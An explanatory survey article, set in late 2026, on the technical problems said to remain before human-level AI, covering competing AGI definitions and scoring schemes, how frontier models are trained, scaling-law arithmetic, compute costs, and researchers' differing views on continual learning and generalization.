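# The technical problems that remain before human-level AI, and how hard each is judged to be

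## What counts as human-level, and how current systems are made

Human-level artificial intelligence, now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches a capable, well-educated person across the full range of mental abilities. The AI systems of late 2026 outdo nearly everyone at some kinds of mental work but still fail at tasks that most people find easy. Researchers disagree about which technical problems remain before human-level AI, and about whether solving them will take ordinary engineering, a few breakthroughs, or even a different kind of system.

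Part of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud about systems that rival the human brain and can do nearly any job that needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. As *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, September 2026) explains, many people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence, although generality and level of ability are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived with those early language models. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term, thinks today's systems still don't qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire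 internet first.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". At the same briefing, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also announced that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026), and no generally accepted test exists. Without a definition, no one can say which problems remain, and each definition in use produces a different list.

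### Four definitions

The best-known definition is in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". On this definition, the problems that matter most are those that stop an AI from holding down a job, such as losing track of a long task or needing a person to check everything. A weakness matters little if no employer would pay to fix it. The charter doesn't specify whether "most" work includes physical work, so robotics may or may not count.

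The wording proved too loose for a contract. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI reached AGI, and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the companies' attempts to define that point. A 2023 agreement reportedly tied it to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit is a poor measure of intelligence, since the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. In October 2025 the companies handed the decision to an independent panel of experts, and in April 2026 they dropped the clause.

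François Chollet, who created the ARC series of puzzle tests, bases his definition of human-level AI on learning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the foundation that runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Under this definition, what a system already knows counts for little, and a system that needs a million examples to learn something a person picks up from five falls short, however well it performs afterwards. The open problems are then learning from little data and learning new things after training has ended. Nobody can test every skill, so the foundation tests unfamiliar games instead, and it warns that even a perfect score on them would not prove AGI.

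*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a person's mind, ability by ability. To count as AGI, a system has to match a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill at each one. The definition leaves out movement, touch and the specialized know-how of particular occupations. Memory, vision, hearing and speed all count, whether or not anyone would pay for them.

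In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, uses a narrower definition, under which an AI must be "as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. This excludes physical tasks and dealing with other people, and Mollick concedes that it also excludes most actual jobs. He judged that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, "almost" met the definition, and he found gaps mostly in taste and judgment. For example, the model's first attempt at rebuilding a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 was accurate but joyless, and the model didn't identify the problem until Mollick complained.

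An AI that excels at desk work but cannot fold a shirt could pass Mollick's test and the one from Hendrycks and colleagues. It would fail Chollet's, because humans can learn to fold shirts, and OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether the AI would qualify. One definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets a much higher bar, requiring AI to equal the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. People can therefore agree about everything a model does and still disagree about how much work is left.

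### The ten-ability score

The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues has the most detailed scoring system of the four. They took their ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by studying which mental test results tend to rise and fall together. Most major human intelligence tests draw on this theory. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The table gives the scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

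| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
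| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what was learned recently | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently, without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is divided into parts, so on-the-spot reasoning, for example, has two points for deduction, four for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), two for understanding other minds, and one each for planning and adapting to feedback. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and the one for adapting. Weighting the ten abilities equally rewards breadth, though Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable. One odd result is that planning a series of actions towards a goal counts for one point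 in a hundred, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. Full marks also require mastery of everything on the list, which is a higher bar than "well-educated" suggests.

These scores are out of date. GPT-5, which scored 57%, came out in August 2025, and several generations of models have followed it. The website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, guessed that the later GPT-5.4, with the right software around it, would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but would not reach full marks on every ability.

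Hendrycks and colleagues themselves point out a deeper problem with the total, which is that strength in one ability can make up for the absence of another. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory storage would score 90%, yet it could not recall yesterday's meeting or stick to a correction that someone gave it last week. A system with nine out of ten on every ability would also score 90%, and it would be far more useful as a colleague. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore advise reporting all ten scores along with the total.

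Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tried to repair the total. Write each ability as a number *s* between 0 and 1, and combine the *n* abilities with a generalized mean:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary average, p = 0 the geometric mean, and p = −1 the harmonic mean. As p falls, the weakest abilities lower the result more. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which reduces GPT-5's score to 24% and GPT-4's to 7%. The score of the system without memory also falls, from 90% to about 38%, while the system with even abilities stays at 90%.

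That ranking makes sense, but the exact figures are less reliable. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. Using one thousandth instead would double the geometric mean of the system without memory, from 25% to 50%.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose scoring AI separately on ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking), rather than giving it a single total. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education would take the same tests as the AI, and the resulting profile would show what share of them the AI beats on each faculty. This would make it clear if a system was above the median on nine faculties but far below it on one. The profiles published so far are of imaginary systems, because several faculties, including learning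 and social cognition, lack good tests.

Averages can mislead within a single ability too. In November 2026 a model's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, one of the great problems of mathematics, passed computer checking. That month Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Humanity's First Exam* that models from several companies get simple picture questions wrong, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Their test has 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average was 85.8% when they had to succeed every time across closely related versions of a question. Across the 18 models in the study, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the weakness in vision seen in GPT-5's score remains.

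### How a frontier model is made and used

Several of these weaknesses come from how companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Such a model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training means adjusting the weights.

The first and broadest stage is pretraining. Engineers gather enormous amounts of text and other data and cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and gives a probability for every token that could come next. A training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 1.39 if that probability was 0.25 and about 0.69 if it was 0.5. The program shifts every weight slightly in the direction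 that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Predicting text well takes some knowledge of the subject as well as grammar, so a model that has to continue a chemistry textbook does better if its weights capture some chemistry.

A pretrained model can continue a text, but it is not yet good at working through a hard problem. To improve this, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it towards whatever earned a reward. The easiest tasks to use are verifiable ones, whose results a computer can check quickly, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding task and three pass. In a common version of the method, the program makes the steps in those three attempts more probable and the steps in the five failures less probable. *AI is advancing far faster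 than our annual report can track*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that developers now train all major general-purpose models this way, and that the resulting progress has been greatest on complex problems with easily verified answers. Where no quick check exists, as with a business strategy or the tone of an essay, developers have a much weaker signal to train on.

Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes current models as "frozen". A model can use new information only through its context window, the text and other input it can take into account at once. A user can paste in a 300-page manual and get good answers about it, but the weights don't change, and the next session starts without the manual. This is why GPT-5 could score ten for reading and zero for storing memories. Long context windows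 partly make up for the missing memory, though Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion" that takes a lot of computation and breaks down on work that builds up over days or weeks.

Much of the work companies now give to AI goes to agents, models that act in steps towards a goal. An agent needs a harness, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of tools. The model replies with an action, such as a command to run a program. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the context window and requests the next step. When the window fills, many harnesses replace the older material with a summary, or save notes to a file that the model can open later.

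The harness can affect a model's score a lot. ARC Prize reports that on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 98.6% in a harness that also preserved its earlier reasoning. So it is hard to say whether a score should be credited to the model or to the whole system. Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system because that is what people use, but they admit that this is a bit like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

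### Three grades of difficulty

To judge how hard the remaining gaps will be to close, Khoja and Hiscott sort advances in AI into three sizes by comparing them with past advances. The smallest is routine engineering, which they call "business-as-usual". It means steadily improving known methods with, for example, better data and faster hardware.

A standard breakthrough is an advance about as large as the first reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024. OpenAI kept the existing kind of network and pretraining, and added reinforcement learning that trained the model to work through a problem at length before answering. Performance in mathematics and programming improved sharply.

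The largest size is a paradigm shift, a fundamental change in how companies build AI, comparable to the pretrained transformer. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the network design behind today's language models. Before pretrained transformers became standard, researchers usually built a separate system for each language task, such as translation or sorting reviews, often with examples that people had labeled by hand. Afterwards, a single model pretrained on raw text could do all of these tasks.

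Khoja, who helped write the ten-ability definition, and Hiscott expect routine engineering to close every gap in the score except long-term memory, which they think needs a standard breakthrough. These grades are judgments, and they depend on the definition as much as the list of gaps does. For example, if an AI only has to recall what a user told it yesterday, a harness that saves and reloads notes may be enough, and that is routine engineering. If it has to become skilled at a new job over several months, as a person does, its weights may have to change. Nobody has yet shown how to do that reliably in a frontier model that is already in use.

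## The view that current methods are enough

Several heads of leading AI companies see no fundamental obstacle between today's models and human-level AI. A few say it has already arrived. Others expect larger versions of the methods they already use to close the remaining gaps, including the lack of long-term memory.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

Greg Brockman was giving a personal opinion when he welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". According to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Siegler quotes a more cautious version from the same briefing, that it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". The education writer Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a claim about history. The first smartphone began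 the smartphone era even though it lacked many features of today's phones. On that reading, no test result available now could prove Brockman wrong.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in July 2026 that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, was already near the threshold, according to 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. In late August, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026) that Altman's date for AGI was the end of 2026. It also reported Jensen Huang as saying on an Nvidia earnings call that for many tasks we can say we have achieved AGI. Limiting the claim to many tasks fits poorly with the idea that AGI is general.

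Huang's evidence was a perfect score on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. Nvidia had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 into a harness called AVO, and the score rose from 30.16% to 100% without any change to the model's weights. The harness kept the agent's memory when the context window filled up, so the agent didn't repeat mistakes. A separate supervisor program monitored the agent for signs that it was repeating unproductive actions and pushed it towards another strategy. Within hours, François Chollet objected that a perfect score on the public demonstration games is not a perfect score on the benchmark.

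Astra's result on the same benchmark is stronger evidence. On Astra's launch page, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. This counts for a lot under Chollet's definition of AGI, but for less under the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Bauschard, who calls Astra "Proto-AGI", finds no public evidence that it does so.

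### Learning inside the context window

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a more detailed case. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”*, he said, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI." But he gave a 90% chance that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" will exist within ten years, and roughly even odds that it will take only one to three years.

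Patel asked how a model with fixed weights could learn a job. Amodei answered that two existing abilities "may just be enough". One is the knowledge and skill that a model gains in training, which is already far broader than any person's. The other is learning from the context window. A person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens, while a model can adapt to all of them at once. Amodei described this as similar to learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term". He regards lengthening the window as an engineering problem of training models on longer inputs and fitting the intermediate results in the chips' memory. A window of 15 million tokens could hold 30,000 tokens of notes a day for 500 days.

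If that falls short, Amodei has other ideas close to current practice. Khoja and Hiscott quote him in August 2025 suggesting that a model's weights could change while it works through its context. By February 2026 he saw a good chance of solving continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after training, within a year or two, and thought it might not be a barrier at all.

Amodei's best example is programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model can read the code into its context and start work. He said that unfamiliarity with the code was not among the main complaints he heard about Anthropic's coding agent.

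Patel replied that code is unusual because it records in writing most of what a programmer needs to know. His own video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's. When he asks a model to pick the best clips from a transcript, he rates the results about seven out of ten, and he has no way to coach it to do better over time. Amodei answered that a capable enough model could study the old interviews, the history of edits and the audience's comments, and ask questions. That would work to the extent that an editor's skill can be put into words.

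In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it a detail whether a system stores memories in its weights or in written notes, as long as it learns and adapts. He said that two years earlier people would have insisted on very long context windows, but notes and shorter windows had gone "unreasonably far". The AI newsletter Interconnects agrees that language models in their current form are "hopeless" at continual learning without memory features, but it puts much of the blame on the products around the models, because hardly anyone gives a model all of their recent work to read.

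### Scaling laws

The main argument for expecting more from current methods is that their results have improved predictably with size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, the largest with over 16 billion weights, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, the average penalty for predicting the next token badly. N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The constants A and B set how much a small model or a small dataset raises the loss, and the exponents a and b set how quickly that increase shrinks as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The sum of the other two terms is the reducible loss.

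Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, since each token passes through all the weights. With ten times the compute, the formula gives the lowest loss when the model is about 2.8 times larger and trains on about 3.5 times as much data. This divides the model-size term by 2.8^0.34 and the data term by 3.5^0.28, both about 1.42, so the reducible loss falls by about 30%. More generally, the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −ab/(a + b), which is −0.154 here.

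Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected these exponents in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered the data for 240 of the training runs from the positions and colors of dots in a published graph, fitted the formula again, and got exponents of 0.348 and 0.366. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the published numbers had made the fit worse. With the new exponents, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 34%, and halving it takes about 50 times the compute instead of about 90.

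The formula also needed correcting because it treats model size and data as separate. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta (2026) found in *Skaling* that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the two separate terms predict. To allow for this, they raised the sum of the two terms to a further power, k. This cut the average error in predicting the loss from 5.2% to 0.7% on the largest runs in their own data. Their approach can also make good predictions about bigger training runs from small ones alone. So the case for predictable loss has become stronger since 2022, although the largest model they tested had 25 billion weights, and OpenAI doesn't publish the size of Astra.

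A model's loss is much easier to predict than its skills. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model, on about 20 tokens per weight. Its loss is about 1.97 according to the re-estimated formula, and ten times the compute would lower that to about 1.92. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token would then rise from 13.9% to 14.6%. These figures don't show whether the larger model can plan a project or notice its own mistakes. The loss is an average over every kind of text, so a skill that affects only a few tokens in a million could improve greatly, or not at all, without visibly changing it.

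Amodei expects skills to emerge anyway, based on experience with earlier models. He told Patel that GPT-1, OpenAI's first model of this kind, trained on a narrow range of literary text and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web and began to generalize. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, a crude form of statistical regression that nobody had taught it. This shows that broad prediction can produce unplanned skills, but not which skills will come next or how much compute they will take.

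### A second way to turn compute into skill

Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem because it rewards success at a task directly. Amodei said that Anthropic sees scores rise with the logarithm of training time, on a wide variety of tasks as well as mathematics contests. If training ten times as long adds ten points to a score, adding another ten points takes ten times as long again. Amodei sees this as the same pattern that pretraining showed. Patel pointed out that there was no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning, so outsiders have much less to check than they do for pretraining.

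He also asked why companies pay for custom environments that train models to use particular office programs if models learn so well from context. Amodei compared the environments to the web pages in GPT-2's training data. He said developers need to cover only enough programs for the model to generalize to the rest. He expects the progression from mathematics contests to code to many other tasks to repeat what happened in pretraining.

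Amodei expresses the most doubt about whether skill at tasks a computer can check will carry over to tasks it can't. He is confident about the checkable tasks and "almost certain" about the others, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He says that models already carry over substantial skill from the first kind to the second. If he is wrong, he expects AI to do everything that can be checked but only some of what can't.

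### Limits that fell

Supporters of this view also point to many failed predictions about what language models could never do. Critics used to say that the models handled grammar but not meaning, or that they couldn't reason. Amodei describes such barriers as "dissolving within the big blob of compute". The phrase comes from a 2017 document, in which he argued that clever techniques matter little compared with a few basics, such as the amount of compute, the quantity and breadth of data, and a training goal that keeps working at larger scale.

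Results since then have mostly supported him. Models that were said to be unable to reason now prove major theorems. In his interview with Patel, Amodei recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, rose from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year and a quarter. Brockman told Stratechery that Astra had "crossed the threshold" in using computers, which would let agents work with software that has no special connection for AI.

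But the history supports a weaker conclusion than the one Amodei draws. The improvement in reasoning required the reasoning models of 2024 as well as greater size, and Khoja and Hiscott count those models as a breakthrough even though the underlying network stayed the same. Brockman himself says that progress looks like a smooth exponential from a distance and like a series of "paradigm shifts" up close. The past therefore gives good reason to doubt that AI needs to abandon neural networks trained on large amounts of data, but much less reason to think that no further inventions are needed.

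Patel thinks the same history suggests that getting models to learn on the job might reveal yet another missing ability. In 2023 Amodei predicted that within three years a model could talk for an hour and be hard to tell apart from a well-educated person. He was right, but Patel had assumed that such a model would also automate much of white-collar work, and it didn't. People then noticed that models couldn't learn on the job. Amodei accepts that some barriers are real, including the need for data, and that models need far more text than a person does to learn language, but he guesses that this "probably doesn't matter".

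### Compute, power and money

Even if scaling keeps working, it becomes increasingly expensive, because each further cut in the loss takes a multiple of the previous compute. A steady rate of improvement therefore requires exponential growth in chips and electricity, unless better methods make up the difference. Training runs were still growing as of September 2026. Axios reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest run so far, on more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train AI) at a site in Texas. Because OpenAI has kept the details private, outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's improvement came from the extra compute.

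In his interview with Patel, Amodei estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that the figure was roughly tripling every year. The table shows his projection and the annual cost, calculated from his figure of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt.

| Year | Capacity (gigawatts) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 | $100–225 billion |
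| 2027 | 30–40 | $300–600 billion |
| 2028 | 100 | $1–1.5 trillion |
| 2029 | 300 | $3–4.5 trillion |

For comparison, the United States uses somewhat less than 500 gigawatts of electricity on average. Amodei projected this trend in his head, so his figures don't show that anyone can build the power stations. At the projected rate, compute grows tenfold about every two years. If training runs grew equally fast, the reducible loss would fall by about a third in that time.

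AI companies have to reserve data centers a year or two ahead, before the revenue that pays for them arrives. Anthropic's annual revenue grew about tenfold a year, from roughly $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. But Amodei said that if he bought $1 trillion of compute a year for 2027 and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. He therefore buys less than his own forecasts of AI progress would seem to justify. Altman is more optimistic. 龙 reports that OpenAI worried in 2025 that revenue wouldn't keep up with its computing bills, and expanded into consumer apps and media partly to have another use for the chips. Revenue then grew so steeply that Altman now finds the worry absurd.

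Amodei doesn't expect compute to triple every year indefinitely. He thinks AI might raise economic growth to 10% or 20% a year, which is far too slow to support that pace once computing takes up a large share of the economy. This limit may not matter if current methods need only a few more years of rapid compute growth, but if they need several more tenfold increases, progress will depend increasingly on getting more skill from the same compute.

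## The view that a few breakthroughs are missing

Many researchers think that neural networks trained on huge amounts of data are the right starting point, but that reaching human-level AI will take at least one more invention, not just bigger networks. Most of them think continual learning is one of the missing capabilities. They disagree about what else is missing and about whether anyone can predict how long an invention will take.

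### Hassabis's list

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has one of the longest lists of missing capabilities, partly because he sets a high standard for AGI, defining it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects his 2025 statements on what was missing. In a January interview he named reasoning, long-term memory and hierarchical planning, which means breaking a goal into steps and those steps into smaller ones. In a later podcast he added continual learning and world models, the internal representations that let a system predict what will happen next and the effects of its actions.

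He also wants AGI to be consistent and inventive. AI systems were very strong at some things and "surprisingly weak" at others, but he expects AGI to be dependable at every mental task. On invention, he asks whether a system that plays Go at world-champion level could have invented the game, or could have arrived at relativity from what Einstein knew.

Reasoning has improved the most since then, and models now prove major theorems. But Hassabis worded his test of invention to exclude this, because he wants systems to come up with new conjectures as well as prove existing ones. The Riemann hypothesis, which an AI helped to prove, was an existing conjecture more than 160 years old. Models are also still inconsistent. In the picture test by Kelly and colleagues, even the best models sometimes missed one version of a question after getting another right.

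Hassabis has nevertheless become more optimistic. In October 2026 he shortened his forecast for AGI from 3–5 years to 2–3, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). The article links the change partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company he runs. That progress is evidence that AI is useful to science, but it doesn't show that any item on his list is solved. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) notes that DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome. In April he had called computing power the biggest bottleneck, so his view is closer to Amodei's than his list suggests.

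### Khoja's grades

In an October 2025 assessment written with substantial input from Hendrycks, Khoja and Hiscott thought only long-term memory needed a breakthrough. The table lists the gaps they expected routine engineering to close and gives their reasons.

| Gap | Evidence in October 2025 | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | On a spatial test, GPT-4o (2024) scored 43.8% and GPT-5 70.8%; people average 88.9% | Scores were rising quickly |
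| Intuitive physics | The best models were barely better than chance at judging whether a video was physically plausible | General progress tends to raise every score |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they got the puzzles as text | The weakness seemed to be in seeing, not reasoning |
| Hearing | Sesame, a startup, had better voice models than the largest AI companies | The large companies had other priorities |
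| Speed | GPT-5 was faster than people at reading, writing and mathematics, but slower at some tasks with images, sound or computers | Known methods were making models faster every year |
| Working memory | On a test of spatial memory, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 59.7%, still below people | Models already matched people at holding text in mind |
| False recall | GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30% of very specific factual questions | Anthropic's models did so far less often |

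Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Another company had already done better on hearing and false recall, so a solution clearly existed. For visual reasoning and working memory, Khoja and Hiscott relied on a trend continuing. For intuitive physics there was no trend, and they wrote only that big improvements would not surprise them.

The grade for on-the-spot reasoning has held up best. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are hard to reconcile with a deep weakness in finding rules, although OpenAI has published too little about the model to rule out that it relies on a new idea. Vision has improved but is still a weak point, as Kelly and colleagues found. The grades for hearing, speed, working memory and false recall are still forecasts without newer scores.

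The exception is long-term memory storage, or continual learning. Khoja and Hiscott don't regard long context windows as a lasting substitute and think a model needs a dedicated solution, perhaps one that permanently changes its weights. They expect a standard breakthrough to be enough because the leading companies are working hard on the problem and already have ideas close to current methods. This is a weaker reason than most of those in the table, because no one had shown a method that worked. The problem was still open in September 2026. Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten says in 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* that models start to lose older, general skills after hundreds of small updates.

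### Patel's argument about jobs

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Amodei, has made the best-known case that continual learning matters more than the other gaps. He argues that employees are valuable because they learn tasks while working, so nobody has to build a training program for each one. In his *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, a biologist describes looking at slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replies that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel agrees, but notes that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that the biologist does a hundred other small things each day that also depend on judgment and local knowledge.

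Current models can't do this. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gave the example of a child learning the saxophone, who blows, listens to the sound and adjusts. No one would learn to play if each student got only one attempt and the teacher then wrote better instructions for the next student, but this is how users have to teach a model. Summaries of earlier work help only partly. Patel found that Anthropic's coding agent would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

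AI companies are also spending money on environments that train models to use particular programs. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. He quotes AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the practice to the era of expert systems. Companies then paid specialists to turn their knowledge into code, and now they pay doctors and scientists to write out examples of their reasoning.

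This is the weakest step in the argument. Teaching a skill once and copying it to every user is cheaper than having each copy learn it separately, as Patel accepts for common tools such as browsers. A company that expected to solve continual learning in two years would still want to sell a model that can use Excel this year. So the spending suggests that the companies don't expect a solution in their next models, but it is only weak evidence of what they expect in the years after that. Patel's comparison between models and employees doesn't depend on this step.

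Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's June essay that the gap is one of degree. In his view, people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and reinforcement learning can work the same way. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but both weaknesses are shrinking. Greenblatt thinks fine-tuning (further training on examples) plus a little reinforcement learning would already handle the podcast tasks that frustrated Patel, but this isn't available as an easy-to-use feature.

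Patel has since changed his mind about how soon the gap will close. In December 2025 he thought it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build that ability. By November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to do AI research as well as the best people within a couple of years, and superintelligence to follow by 2030. But he still thinks the ability is missing. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that AIs are "worse than humans at almost everything" and that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematics problems but can't be his video editor. He now thinks AI research is unusually easy to automate because much of it can be measured, for example by how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters a new video game.

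### Sutskever on generalization

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 after almost a decade and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), sees poor generalization, the ability to perform well in situations unlike those met in training, as a more basic problem. In November 2025 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If Sutskever is right, continual learning alone would not be enough. A model could update its weights every night and still do its job poorly if each lesson helped only with nearly identical cases.

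Sutskever also thinks that scaling has become a less useful way forward. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) summarizes his history of the field, in which 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. More data, weights and computing power still bring progress, but he doubts that they can repeat the leaps of the previous decade. That makes good research ideas the scarcer resource. He still seeks computing power, though, and in July 2026 SSI got access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

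Sutskever's company, SSI, had published no research by late August 2026, so outsiders have little to judge. That month, a partner at one of SSI's investors called an unnamed new model the most important release of the year, and an unverified rumor credited a smaller laboratory with a breakthrough in continual learning. 机器之心 connected both to SSI, but neither is evidence that Sutskever has solved anything.

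Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, thinks Sutskever was right but "early". In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he argues that coding agents now do so much of the engineering that good ideas can matter far more than good execution. He expects this to make experiments much easier but not to change the nature of the models much.

An experiment by Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, gives some idea of what has driven progress so far. They trained small models using different combinations of publicly known model-building methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods made it only 3.7 times as efficient. This fits Sutskever's complaint, because it suggests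 that developers have improved what models learn from more than how they learn. But it also shows how far developers can get with steady work on data. The experiment covered only pretraining, and its largest runs used about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a hundred-millionth of the number Greenblatt, writing in 2025, expected frontier runs to use soon.

### Dating an invention that nobody has made

People who agree that the remaining problems are solvable can still disagree about how long solving them will take. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who joined Anthropic in May 2026 according to DoNews, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that the problems were "tractable, but they're still difficult". He thought AGI was about a decade away. Khoja and Hiscott, who wrote partly in response to him, also called the problems tractable but expected them to take only a few years.

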